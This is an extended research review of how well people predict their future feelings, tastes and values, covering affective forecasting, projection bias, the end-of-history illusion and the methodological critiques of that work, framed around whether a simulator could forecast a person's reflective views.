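Levine and colleagues assigned the questions at random and kept the event the same, so their experiments show that the usual method exaggerates the bias. Wilson and Gilbert's recoding shows that the meta-analysis is too fragile to establish that people predict the intensity of their feelings without error. Neither side's evidence casts much doubt on the claim that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general mood.

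### Intensity, frequency and mood

Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, tried to settle the matter by asking about each aspect of feeling separately. In one study, 643 students predicted how they would feel two days after learning an exam grade. In another, 706 people predicted how they would feel if Donald Trump won the 2016 American presidential election, both in the week of the election and three weeks after it. The researchers left out people who thought both candidates would be bad, or both good. Participants in both studies later reported how they felt. The table shows how far the average forecast exceeded the average report.

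| What people predicted | Exam | Election, same week | Election, three weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings "in general" | 2.02 | 1.32 | 1.98 |
| Intensity of feeling about the event | 0.36 | about 0 | 0.18 |
| Frequency of that feeling | 1.16 | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Effect on mood | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.76 |

The scales had 9 points, except those for frequency and mood in the election study, which had 11, with each step representing a tenth of the day. People were right about how strongly they would feel about Trump's victory, but they overestimated how much of the day they would spend in a mood that matched it (happy if they welcomed the result, angry or scared otherwise). The overestimate was about 8 percentage points in the first week and 18 points three weeks later.

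This roughly fits both explanations. Students who overestimated how often they would think about their grade also tended to overestimate how often they would be happy or unhappy about it. The error about mood grew, as one would expect if people adapt without foreseeing that they will.

The overly gloomy forecasts in the study by Moeck and colleagues also suggest that the error about mood is real. Participants were predicting their mood for the whole week, so it is harder to argue that they confused it with their feelings about one event.

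### How far off individuals are

In the exam study, the average error for intensity was only 0.36, but the errors had a standard deviation of 2.27. If they were roughly bell-shaped, the typical student was wrong by about 1.8 points on a 9-point scale. The same calculation gives about 1.5 points for intensity in the week of the election. As a group, people predicted this almost perfectly, but a counsellor who took one person's forecast literally would often be far off.

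The other way to judge individual forecasts is by their correlation with what people later felt. In 2012, Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed the raw data from earlier affective forecasting studies because they suspected that the usual focus on average bias made people look worse at forecasting than they are. The Association for Psychological Science quotes Gosling's conclusion that people are "not as hopeless" as the literature suggests. The average correlation is still fairly low. Levine and colleagues give it as 0.28 across 16 studies (the Association for Psychological Science counts 11), which means that forecasts account for about 8% of the variation between people in how they later felt.

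That figure may understate people's self-knowledge, because so many studies ask how people feel "in general". In the 2008 election study, the correlation was 0.30 for people who reported their feelings in general and 0.89 for those who reported their feelings about the result.

But the correlation of 0.89 overstates people's insight in a different way, because it combines Obama's supporters with McCain's. It takes little insight to predict that a candidate's supporters will be happier about his victory than his opponent's supporters will. If the later reports were about as spread out as the forecasts, the difference between the two camps would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.55. The correlation within each camp would then be around 0.75, which is still high.

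In the exam study from the same paper, the correlation for feelings about the grade was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues suggest this was because students had to forecast their reaction to "a lower grade than you expect", which could mean anything from a slight disappointment to failing the exam.

People do better when they know what is coming. In *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, Christophe and Hansenne (2021) asked 295 adults to choose a personal event that was almost certain to happen in four weeks, such as signing for a new home or having dinner at their mother-in-law's, and to predict how they would feel about it on a scale from 1 to 10. They then phoned them within eight hours of the event to ask how they felt. Predicted and actual feelings had a correlation of 0.70. This again combines good and bad events, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a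 correlation of about 0.6 within each kind. On average, people felt better than they had predicted, by 0.79 points for bad events and 0.28 for good ones, so the usual bias was reversed for good events.

A high correlation can also come from feelings that don't change. The best check on this is Doré, Meksin and colleagues' (2016) *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, which followed 202 Americans for ten years after the attacks and asked them to rate their current emotions and predict their emotions one, two and seven years ahead. On average, the forecasts of sadness, fear and anger were never off by more than 0.16 points on a 5-point scale. People who predicted stronger negative emotions later reported stronger ones, and this relationship was weaker but still present after the researchers adjusted for how people felt when they made the forecast.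 So the forecasts contained some information that a no-change forecast would not have.

People also correctly predicted which emotions would last. Just after the attacks, they felt about as much fear as anger. They predicted that a year later their anger would exceed their fear by 0.50 points, and the actual difference was 0.52.

This is probably close to the best that people can do. The attacks had already happened, so nobody had to imagine them, and the questions were about the attacks rather than life in general. Only about a tenth of the original participants completed all four surveys, and those who did may have been unusually steady in their feelings.

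How well people predict their own feelings depends on the task, so saying that they can't is too simple an excuse for a simulator that can't either. The simulator's developer could cite 0.28 and a critic could cite 0.70, but those figures are for different tasks.

### From a feeling to a value

Suppose Ana predicts that touring a slaughterhouse would upset her 80 out of 100. The research suggests that she may be about right if she means how she will feel when she thinks about the tour, but that she will probably overestimate how much it will lower her mood over the following month. Neither forecast directly shows whether she will still rate the importance of animals' interests at 5.

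People often learn what they care about from how they react, so Ana seems more likely to move to 7 if the tour horrifies her than if it bores her. But she might also decide that blood upsets her wherever she sees it, even in an operating theatre, and that her distress is little evidence of how we should treat animals. To predict her answer, we would need to know both how strong the feeling will be and what she will conclude from it.

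Mood is an even poorer guide to what people value. Levine and colleagues give the example of parents who have lost a child, whose general mood years later may be much as it was before, but who still will not let their other children play in traffic. Likewise, the assistant professors who failed to get tenure may have ended up nearly as happy as their colleagues and still thought tenure well worth having. Even if a simulator correctly predicted that Ana would be cheerful again a week after the tour, the tour might still have changed her opinions.

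Errors about feelings may reveal errors about values, because much of the coping that people fail to foresee consists of changing their minds. The woman whose engagement ended feels better partly because she now thinks less of her former fiancé. If she had predicted two months of misery, her mistake was partly about what she would come to believe and care about. The research on immune neglect measured her happiness, not her opinion of him, so it is only indirect evidence that people misjudge how their values will change.

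## Projection bias: expecting one's tastes to stay as they are

People who fail to foresee how they will come to see a lost fiancé or a refused promotion may be making a more general mistake, assuming that they will go on wanting what they want now. Economists call this projection bias. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They interpret the research on tenure and illness as showing that people fail to foresee how far they will adapt. They also cite a study in which healthy people guessed what life with a serious illness would be like. The guesses moved closer to patients' own reports after people thought about adaptation, but further away after exercises meant to counter focalism by drawing attention to the rest of life.

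Their model is a weighted average:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here c is the thing consumed, such as a snack or a coat, s is the person's state when consuming it, such as hunger, and s′ is their state when making the forecast. The person's true enjoyment of c in state s (economists call it utility) is u(c, s), and ũ is the enjoyment they predict. The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much present tastes influence the forecast.

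Suppose Ana has just had lunch and has to order a snack for five o'clock next Tuesday, when she will be hungry. When she is hungry, crisps are worth 8 to her and an apple 5. When she is full, crisps are worth 2 and an apple 4.

| | Predicted value of crisps | Predicted value of apple | Ana orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 8 | 5 | crisps |
| α = 0.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 | crisps |
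| α = 1 | 2 | 4 | apple |

With α = 0 she predicts perfectly, and with α = 1 she assumes she will feel as she does now. With α = 0.5 she knows hunger will make crisps more attractive, but she expects their value to rise by only 3 points, when it will rise by 6. She still orders the right snack, because a biased forecast changes a decision only if it reverses the order of the options. Here that happens only when α is above 0.6.

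The model assumes that Ana knows which state she will be in and misjudges only its effect on her. For convenience, Loewenstein and colleagues also use one α for every kind of state. In a 2000 draft of the paper, they point out that people who aren't addicted to anything can probably imagine thirst better than a craving for cocaine.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 people in Amsterdam free snacks at work, which they had to choose a week in advance. They could have fruit or something less healthy (crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar). Some chose right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungry. The snack would arrive at one of these same two times, and the researchers told them which. Each of the four combinations had 50 people. The table shows how many in each group ordered an unhealthy snack.

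| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose when hungry** | 78% | 42% |
| **Chose after lunch** | 56% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, since being hungry later raised the share ordering an unhealthy snack by 30 to 36 percentage points. But hunger at the time of choosing raised the share by another 16 to 22 points, although it had no bearing on what they would want a week later. If we treat these shares as a direct measure of taste, people who were hungry when they chose behaved as if α were about 0.3, and people who had just eaten behaved as if it were about 0.4. These estimates are rough because the share of people who order a snack doesn't measure its utility to them.

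When the researchers came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. Between 62% and 82% of those who had ordered fruit now took something unhealthy, and hardly anyone switched the other way. These figures imply that 92% of the people who were hungry both times took an unhealthy snack in the end, as did 70% of those who had just eaten lunch both times.

Projection bias can't explain these changes. Some people chose after lunch what snack they would eat after lunch on another day, so they had no change in hunger to predict. Yet the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26% in advance to 70% on the day. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that these people knew what they would want and were trying to make themselves eat better later.

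This makes the main result harder to interpret. Loewenstein and colleagues say that the data fit their model exactly, but they treat the choices of people whose hunger was the same both times as true preferences. If the final choices show true preferences instead, the hungry people who ordered for after lunch (42% ordered something unhealthy) came closer to what people wanted after lunch than those who had just eaten (26%). Participants also placed orders rather than making predictions, so hunger may have weakened their resolve to eat fruit without affecting what they expected to want.

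Loewenstein and Adler's coffee mug study, described in the 2000 draft, avoids this problem because it asked for predictions. People usually demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Students at two universities saw a mug, imagined owning it, and predicted the lowest price at which they would sell it. After a delay, they got the mug and set a real price. The predictions averaged $3.73 at one university and $3.27 at the other, and the real prices averaged $5.40 and $4.56. Only 36 students made predictions, but no answer would have seemed more virtuous than another, and they still underestimated how much owning the mug would raise its value to them.

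In some experiments, people predicted too much change in their tastes rather than too little. Read and van Leeuwen cite experiments by Kahneman and Snell in which people greatly overestimated how quickly they would tire of the same food or music, and another experiment in which people expected to want more variety in their snacks than they did when the time came. Fitting these results would take a negative α in the formula, which the model rules out. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as another possible exception. People seem to expect to get used to it, but some studies find that it irritates them more over time, so they get even the direction of the change wrong.

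### Coats ordered on cold days

Projection bias also affects purchases of things that last. Suppose a coat will be worn on 100 days and is worth $1 a day to Ana on average, but $1.60 on a day as cold as today. It costs $120. Its true value to her is $100, so she should not buy it. With projection bias she values it at

100 × 1 + α × 100 × (1.60 − 1) = 100 + 60α

which is $130 if α is 0.5. She orders the coat, and when the weather turns milder she has a reason to send it back.

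Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested this prediction on real orders of cold-weather clothing. The data covered two million orders, according to *Psychology and Economics*, DellaVigna's (2007) survey of field evidence. Conlin and colleagues estimate that the probability of a return rises by 3.95 percent if the temperature is 30°F lower on the day of the order. Without projection bias, cold weather on that day should not affect returns, or should slightly reduce them, because cold days tend to be followed by more cold days. Conlin and colleagues also fitted a version of the model to the data and estimated α at about 0.5, which means customers' forecasts were about halfway between their present and future tastes.

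Returns are better evidence of projection bias than sales. People may buy more coats on cold days simply because the cold reminds them that they need one, but extra returns suggest that some of the buyers made a mistake. That mistake may have been about the weather rather than their tastes. DellaVigna notes that customers may have expected a colder winter than they got, and they could have done so while knowing how much they would like a warm coat in each kind of weather.

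Another possibility is salience. A cold day may draw so much attention to warmth that people give too little thought to price or fit, without forming any forecast of their future tastes. Salience is also hard to separate from projection bias in research on other products. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day* summarises a study in which people bought more convertibles in warm, sunny weather, and traded them in sooner if they had bought them during a warm spell. The researchers attribute this to "projection bias or salience". *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables*, by Bonan et al. (2024), reports that customers of an Italian online retailer bought more air conditioners on hot days. They also compared fewer products before buying and chose less efficient ones, a pattern that models of memory and attention can explain.

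There is less evidence on habit. Most of the formal work by Loewenstein and colleagues is about people who get used to a higher standard of living and don't foresee how much they will then need to feel satisfied. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, such people plan to spend too much early in life, and then spend even more than they planned. Many households do save less than they intend to, but weak self-control would have the same effect.

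### How a simulator could correct the bias

If the model is right and α is known, we can undo the bias. The formula implies that

predicted change = (1 − α) × actual change

so dividing the predicted change by 1 − α gives the actual one. With α at 0.5, every predicted change should be doubled. If the formula applied to Ana's forecast that a month of study would take her from 5 to 6, the corrected forecast would be 5 + 1/0.5 = 7. A simulator could make this correction even though Ana didn't, provided its developer had records of what many people had forecast about themselves and what happened later.

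The correction has limits even in theory. It leaves Ana's forecast for ten years from now as it was, because she predicted no change. If α were 1, everyone would predict no change, and their forecasts would contain no information about the future. Doubling the predicted change also doubles any noise in it. If Ana would have said 5 or 7 on another day, the corrected forecast would have been 5 or 9. The best correction in practice is therefore smaller than the formula suggests. A developer who estimated the correction from past records would get this smaller value automatically, because noise in people's forecasts weakens their relationship with the outcomes.

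People can also partly correct for this bias. Loewenstein and colleagues mention shoppers who know they buy too much when hungry and so avoid shopping on an empty stomach, even though each purchase would still seem sensible at the time. In an experiment cited in the 2000 draft, items not on their shopping lists made up 34% of purchases by shoppers who had been asked to eat a muffin first, compared with 51% for the other shoppers.

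A simulator may still have this bias, even though it doesn't get hungry. Everything Ana said in her interview reflects her tastes that day, so a model that imitates her closely may carry those tastes into its forecast, much as she does.

### Expecting one's later self to make mistakes

People can also mispredict their choices when their tastes don't change. In *Noisy Foresight*, a 2022 working paper since published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, Chakraborty and Kendall gave participants a dollar to invest. In one version of the task, participants could withdraw any part of it at once and receive 1.5 times that amount. The rest stayed in a project that had an even chance of paying 2.2 times the amount left in it. Otherwise it paid less, for example 0.3 times the amount, but participants could then turn this down and get back the amount they had left in.

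Anyone who prefers more money to less would take the fallback over a return of 0.3, so it should not matter whether the bad return is 0, 0.3 or 0.7. The 249 participants in this part of the study each played 20 versions of the task. The researchers excluded about 15% of them for choosing the smaller sum more than twice. The rest almost always took the fallback when they should have, but about 60% of them invested less when the bad return was lower. Among those who had also passed a separate test of basic consistency, the average investment in one set of comparable tasks was 75 cents when the bad return equalled the fallback and 49 cents when it was zero. Participants did no better in later rounds, after repeatedly turning down the bad return.

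Chakraborty and Kendall compared several explanations, and the one that fitted best is what they call the "noisy self" model. People act as if their later self will usually pick the better option but will sometimes slip, more often when the options are close in value. The expected probability of picking option A over option B is

q = exp(ν × u(A)) / [exp(ν × u(A)) + exp(ν × u(B))]

where ν measures how much confidence people have in their later self. If ν is 0 they expect to toss a coin, and as ν grows they expect to choose perfectly. Suppose ν is 1, a person has left the whole dollar in the project, and utility is simply the amount of money. If the bad return is 0, she expects to accept it by mistake 27% of the time, so the fallback of $1 seems to be worth only 73 cents. If the bad return is 0.7, she expects to slip 43% of the time, but each slip costs only 30 cents and the fallback seems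 to be worth 87 cents. She therefore invests less when the bad return is 0.

The fit improved further when the model also allowed people to give less weight to later steps, even though all the money arrived at the same time. In this version, about 90% of participants forecast their own actions imperfectly. A model in which people forget the fallback altogether fit less well. In the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions* (2026), Kendall says that people tend to think forwards in time and don't ask how tomorrow's choice should affect today's.

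This is a different mechanism from projection bias. Participants wanted more money at both steps, so u(c, s) and u(c, s′) are equal, and the projection formula predicts a perfect forecast for any α. Because their tastes didn't change, a simulator would gain nothing by doubling the predicted change. It would do better to assume that they will repeat their choices from earlier rounds, which the participants knew about but didn't use in their own forecasts.

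But the researchers inferred the participants' expectations from their investments, so the experiment doesn't show that people would give the wrong answer if asked. Nearly all of them would presumably have said they would take a dollar over 30 cents. So a person may be able to predict their own choice correctly and still not use that prediction when making a decision, and a simulator that imitated the decision would copy the failure.

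### Whether reflection can count as a state

The 2000 draft defines a state broadly, to include everything that affects a person's enjoyment apart from what she is consuming at that moment, and gives addiction, depression and peer pressure as examples. The algebra also allows s to be "having studied and discussed the question for a month". Ana's forecast would then lie between her present view and her reflective view, and the correction from 6 to 7 would be justified.

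However, the evidence for the model is about hunger, weather and getting used to things, which differ from studying in important ways. Ana has been hungry thousands of times and can remember what it is like, but she has never been someone who has read those books. To imagine that accurately, she would need to know what the books say and whether she would find them convincing, and if she knew that, she would already have done much of the reflecting.

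The correction also depends on Ana predicting the direction of the change correctly. People know that hunger makes food more attractive, but a month of study might move Ana's view either way, depending on the reading list. If she predicts 6 and ends up at 4, her forecast is off by 2 points and the "corrected" forecast of 7 is off by 3.

Tastes and opinions also respond differently to a forecast of change. Knowing that she will want crisps at five o'clock gives Ana no reason to want them now. But if she expects to find good grounds in the books for rating animals' interests higher, she already has some reason to do so. Once she had fully accounted for this, she would expect her rating to rise about as much as fall, and her best single forecast would be her present view. So people who predict that they will hold the same views after studying are not necessarily showing projection bias. How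 far this applies to Ana depends on whether her rating is more like a belief, which evidence can correct, or more like a taste.

Even if reflection did work like hunger, the 0.5 from the catalogue orders would be of little use, because an estimate of α from one kind of forecast shouldn't be used to correct another, such as thirst to correct craving. A developer would need to estimate α from people who predicted their views before a period of study and then completed it. For the correction to work, their views would have to move in the direction they predicted, further than they predicted, and by a similar ratio across topics. The organisers of a citizen panel could collect such data by adding one question to their first-day survey of members.

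## How well people predict changes in their own values

Ana predicted that she would still answer 5 in ten years. If she thinks new evidence is as likely to lower her rating as to raise it, 5 is the best single forecast she can make. If she just can't imagine changing, her forecast may be a mistake. These two cases are hard to tell apart in the best-known research on how people predict their own values.

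*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed over 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. People of all ages expected to change less in the next ten years than people ten years older remembered changing over the previous ten. The researchers call this the end-of-history illusion because people seem to think they have only now become the person they will always be.

### Ten years remembered and ten years predicted

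Nearly all the participants came from the website of a French television programme about happiness, and about four in five were women. In the first study, 7,519 people filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire. They were then randomly assigned to fill it in again either as they would have done ten years earlier or as they thought they would in ten years' time. The researchers measured the size, but not the direction, of the difference between each person's two sets of ratings. They compared the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds, and so on for every age, so that both groups were describing the same decade of life.

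In the second study, 2,717 people did the same for the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. In the third, 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. They said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, or would be the same in ten years.

In all three studies, people predicted they would change less than others remembered having changed. The published coefficients imply gaps of roughly 0.3 standard deviations for personality, 0.9 for values and 0.4 for preferences. The gaps for values and preferences were smaller among older people but did not disappear.

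People looking back may have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, Quoidbach and colleagues used an American panel study, MIDUS, in which 3,808 adults had described their personalities twice, about ten years apart. The panel used a different questionnaire from theirs, so they compared intraclass correlations, which equal 1 when two sets of ratings are identical. The correlation was 0.52 between the panel's two actual ratings, 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. The researchers did not run this check for values.

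A last study, of 170 people, measured the mistake in money. Participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but people ten years older would pay only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform in the coming week. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubts the comparison is fair. Someone looking back may have disliked the band's later albums or seen it several times since, and nobody can know such things in advance about a current favourite.

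### Ellenberg's objection

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more basic problem, which would remain even if everybody's memory were perfect. Suppose Ana, who is now at 5, is equally likely to be at 3 or at 7 in ten years. The average of her possible scores is (3 + 7) / 2 = 5, so her best single forecast is 5 and her predicted change is 0. But she will certainly change by 2 points. If c is her present score and P is her later one, then

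|c − average of P| ≤ average of |c − P|

On the left, possible moves up and down cancel before we measure the distance, while on the right we measure each distance first, so nothing cancels. The two sides are equal only if Ana knows she won't move up or knows she won't move down.

Each predictor gives a single number, so the study measures their expected change as shown on the left. Each person looking back reports one actual change, and the average of many such changes is the quantity on the right. A thousand people in Ana's position would predict no change and, ten years later, correctly remember a change of 2 points. The researchers would find a large illusion even though nobody had made a mistake.

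Knowing something about the direction of change only partly solves the problem. Suppose Ana's score is now 5, and she has a 70% chance of moving to 7 and a 30% chance of moving to 3. If she predicts her average later score, 5.8, she predicts a change of 0.8, but her score will change by 2 in one direction or the other. She appears to foresee only 40% of the size of the change, much as someone with projection bias would, even though her prediction is exactly right on average.

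The objection affects some of the studies more than others.

| Study | What people predicted | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, including the comparison with the panel | A rating for each item | Yes |
| Values | A rating for each value | Yes |
| Follow-up on "change as a person" | An amount of change | Not directly |
| Preferences | Same or different | Not directly, but there is a similar problem |
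| Concert | A price | No |

In the follow-up, Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people either how much they had changed as a person in the past ten years or how much they would change in the next ten. Those asked about the next ten years still predicted less change than the others remembered. Because the question was about the amount of change, changes in opposite directions shouldn't cancel out, though they might if people answer by imagining one typical future self and comparing it with their present self.

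The problem with the preference study comes from reducing answers to "same" or "different". Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. The best prediction for each is "the same", so a perfectly informed person would predict no changes but later remember two, on average. Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" (1) to "certainly different" (4), which the researchers reduced to two categories. On the original scale, the effect was only about a third as large. That makes sense if many people predicted "probably the same". Their predictions would score 2, while people who remembered that 40% of their favourites had changed would average 2.2.

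The objection doesn't apply to the concert prices because prices can be meaningfully averaged. If half of a band's fans will later value a ticket at $130 and the other half at $30, a fan who doesn't know which half she will be in should offer about $80, which will also be the fans' average offer later.

*Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a blog post by a psychologist whom a magazine had asked for a second opinion, concludes that Ellenberg was right. It also reports that the effect largely disappeared when commenters on his blog reanalysed the raw data, although only some of the data sets allowed this reanalysis. An informal reanalysis can't settle the matter, but the objection applies fully to the study of values, which had the largest gap of the three.

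### Following the same people

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) compared American students' predictions with their later ratings of themselves. They surveyed 155 students twice, a year apart, and another 203 just before graduation and four months later. In the first survey, the students rated their personality and the importance of ten values, and predicted how they would rate them the next time. In the second, they rated them again and tried to remember their first ratings. The graduating students also took a second, longer personality questionnaire and a ten-question quiz.

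Averaged across the six measures, and again ignoring direction, predicted changes were 0.72 standard deviations smaller than actual changes, and remembered changes were 0.51 smaller. The gap between predicted and remembered change, which Quoidbach and colleagues had measured, was only 0.18.

This design doesn't answer Ellenberg's objection, since the students still had to predict with a single number. It also introduces a problem, because noise in people's answers makes them seem to change more than they do. Suppose Ana's stable view is 5, but on any given day she is equally likely to say 4 or 6. Her answers on two different days will be 2 points apart half the time, so she will seem to change by 1 point on average. But when she makes a prediction, she has just given her present answer and is in the same mood, so she may well write down the same number again. She will then seem to have underestimated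 how much she would change, even though she was right that her view would stay the same.

If the noise is bell-shaped and a measure has retest reliability r, noise alone produces an average apparent change of about 1.13 × √(1 − r) standard deviations. The shorter personality questionnaire had a retest reliability of 0.795 over two weeks in a separate sample, which gives 0.51 standard deviations. The longer one had a reliability of 0.923, which gives 0.31.

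People predicted too little change on five of the six measures, and the longer questionnaire was the exception. We would expect this if noise caused much of the apparent error, because the longer questionnaire was the most reliable measure. But this is only one exception, and the two questionnaires also used different answer scales. Molouki and colleagues give no retest reliability for the values measure. The quiz had different questions each time, so luck could change a student's score even if their knowledge stayed the same.

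Measurement noise also weakens the comparison with the MIDUS panel. If the panel's questionnaire had a short-term reliability of 0.80, people whose real traits correlated at 0.65 over the decade would have produced ratings that correlated at 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52. The figures for predicted and actual personality were also 0.65 and 0.52, so a moderate amount of noise could explain the whole difference. If the questionnaire was more reliable than that, noise would explain only part of it.

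### Optimism, and what sorting by outcome does

Molouki and colleagues also looked at the direction of change. People in a separate sample saw increases in all five personality traits, and in nine of the ten values, as improvements. The table shows results from the year-long study's shorter personality questionnaire, which used a scale from 0 to 100. The last row is the weighted average of the other two.

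| | People | Predicted change | Actual change | Prediction minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 78 | +3.62 | −12.25 | +15.87 |
| Improved | 77 | +7.73 | +13.07 | −5.34 |
| Everyone | 155 | +5.66 | +0.33 | +5.33 |

The students who declined had expected to improve, and their predictions were off by about three times as much as those of the students who improved. Molouki and colleagues conclude that people specifically overlook the possibility of getting worse.

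But grouping people by how their self-ratings changed produces large errors in both groups even if nobody is biased. If every student had predicted the true average change of +0.33, those who declined would have been 12.6 points too optimistic and those who improved 12.7 points too pessimistic. Some students counted as declining only because they had rated themselves unusually high the first time or unusually low the second, which they could hardly have predicted.

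Sorting can't explain why the errors were so much larger among students who declined, but general optimism could. If every student had predicted +5.66, the errors would have been 17.9 points for those who declined and 7.4 for the other group, close to the actual imbalance. The students who declined were therefore not necessarily worse than the others at anticipating decline.

Across all six measures, the 155 students overestimated their improvement by an average of 0.22 standard deviations. The optimism itself seems real. It appears in the average for all the students, so it doesn't depend on sorting them, and random noise largely cancels in an average. Ellenberg's objection doesn't apply either, because people who don't know whether they will rise or fall should be right on average.

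The students' predictions also contained a little information, since those who improved had predicted about 4 points more than those who declined. From the published averages and spreads, we can calculate a skill score of about 0.01, using squared errors and a no-change forecast as the baseline. The students therefore did about as well as if they had all predicted no change. Subtracting 5.33 points from every prediction would raise the score to about 0.11.

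### Life satisfaction over nine years

A larger study found worse forecasts, though of life satisfaction rather than values. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used later data from the MIDUS panel. In the panel's second wave, 2,390 adults with an average age of 55 rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating in ten years. They rated their lives again about nine years later.

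When people predicted how their life satisfaction would change, 37.7% were accurate, 26.4% predicted too much change and 35.9% predicted too little. If the end-of-history illusion applied to life satisfaction, most people would have predicted too little. The 35.9% may itself be too high, because noise can make stable satisfaction look like change. Adults under 60 tended to overestimate their future satisfaction, while older people tended to underestimate it.

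People's ratings of their lives nine years later correlated at 0.52 with their original ratings, but at only 0.36 with their own forecasts. Combined with the published averages and spreads, these correlations imply a skill score of about −0.55 against the no-change forecast, again using squared errors. Adding the forecasts to a simple statistical model based on the original ratings would increase the share of variation it explains in later ratings only from 27.0% to 27.4%.

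People may have firmer beliefs about how satisfaction changes with age than about how values do. Many expect life to improve until late middle age and then get worse. When such a belief is wrong, it makes their forecast less accurate than repeating their present answer would be. Ana may have no comparable belief about whether people become more concerned about animals with age. So Harris and Busseri's results show that people sometimes predict too much change in themselves, but they don't show that people do this when predicting their values.

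### Memory, culture and values that compete

The gap between remembered and predicted change also differs between cultures. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked 82 British students and 135 Chinese students in Macau about their values. About half of each group looked back ten years, and the rest looked ahead. All the students rated the importance of ten values on a nine-point scale. They also said directly how much their values had changed or would change, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

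| | Past ten years | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **Average change across ten values** | | |
| British students | 1.61 | 1.09 |
| Chinese students | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| **Direct rating of change** | | |
| British students | 5.10 | 3.83 |
| Chinese students | 4.68 | 4.67 |

When British and Chinese students rated each value separately, the two groups predicted almost exactly the same amount of change. The British students had a gap between remembered and predicted change because they remembered more change than the Chinese students did. Such a gap therefore isn't enough to show that people predict badly.

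The direct ratings avoid Ellenberg's objection, and the British students still expected less change than they remembered. Their average age was about 22, however, so they were comparing ages 12 to 22 with ages 22 to 32, and they may well have changed more in the earlier decade. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults under 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but did not expect either trait to change in the next ten, which roughly matches how these traits usually develop. Real differences in how much people change from one decade to the next can't explain the gap that Quoidbach and colleagues found, because they compared memories and predictions of the same decade of life.

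Guo and Spina also asked a smaller group how much they had changed as a person in the past year, or would change in the next. The British students again rated past change higher than future change (4.87 against 3.83), while the Chinese students rated the two about the same (4.39 and 4.36). Age is a less likely explanation over such a short period.

Guo and Spina propose that British students feel further away from their past selves and infer that they must have changed a lot. In the ten-year study, this explained only about 0.08 of the 1.14-point gap in ratings of change as a person. Guo and Spina also suggest that Westerners may be overestimating their past change rather than underestimating their future change. Either is possible, because nobody measured how much these students really changed.

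People also predict quite a lot of change in their values if the question encourages it. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, asked people to rate their past, present and future values side by side. In part of their first study, 62 British students expected both values such as equality and helpfulness and values such as power and wealth to become more important to them. When researchers have followed people over time, these two groups of values have usually moved in opposite directions.

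This suggests that people can overlook conflicts between their values, an error largely separate from expecting too much or too little change overall. If Ana predicts that both equality and wealth will matter more to her, a simulator could take into account that one usually gains at the expense of the other. But it shouldn't apply this pattern automatically, because she could rate both higher and still change which one she puts first. In a later study by Foad and colleagues, older participants showed some sign of recognising the conflict.

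### What people believe about change in general

In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 American adults to rate how much 25 characteristics change, for people on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. They then compared the ratings with eight panel studies of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands.

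The participants had a fair idea of what changes most. Their average ratings correlated at 0.59 with the net changes in the panels. But they thought, often wrongly, that all five major personality traits changed less than life satisfaction and self-esteem. Between ages 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.51, while self-esteem rose by only 0.22.

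Neither Ellenberg's objection nor noise in individual answers is much of a problem here, because people rated the amount of change directly and the panel figures are averages over many people. However, the ratings ran from "not at all" to "a lot", so we can't work out from them how many points of change people expected. They show only that people thought personality was more stable, relative to other things, than it is.

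These were also beliefs about people in general. Someone could be right about the average person and wrong about herself, or the reverse. Wright and colleagues cite research in which people expected to change less than others would, so the participants might have predicted even more stability if asked about their own futures. But the 25 characteristics did not include values such as equality or security, and averages hide changes that cancel out.

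### Asking for a spread of answers

People may well underestimate how much their values will change, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably, or by how much. Most of the evidence comes from single-number predictions, which would show too little change even if people predicted as well as possible. Direct ratings of change are less prone to this problem, but they depend on memory, and the Chinese students showed no gap. There is stronger evidence that people are too optimistic about their own improvement, at least among young adults.

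Researchers could test this better by asking people how far they expect their future answers to be from their present ones, then following them over time to measure the actual change. They could also repeat the questions after a week or two to estimate how much of the later change was noise.

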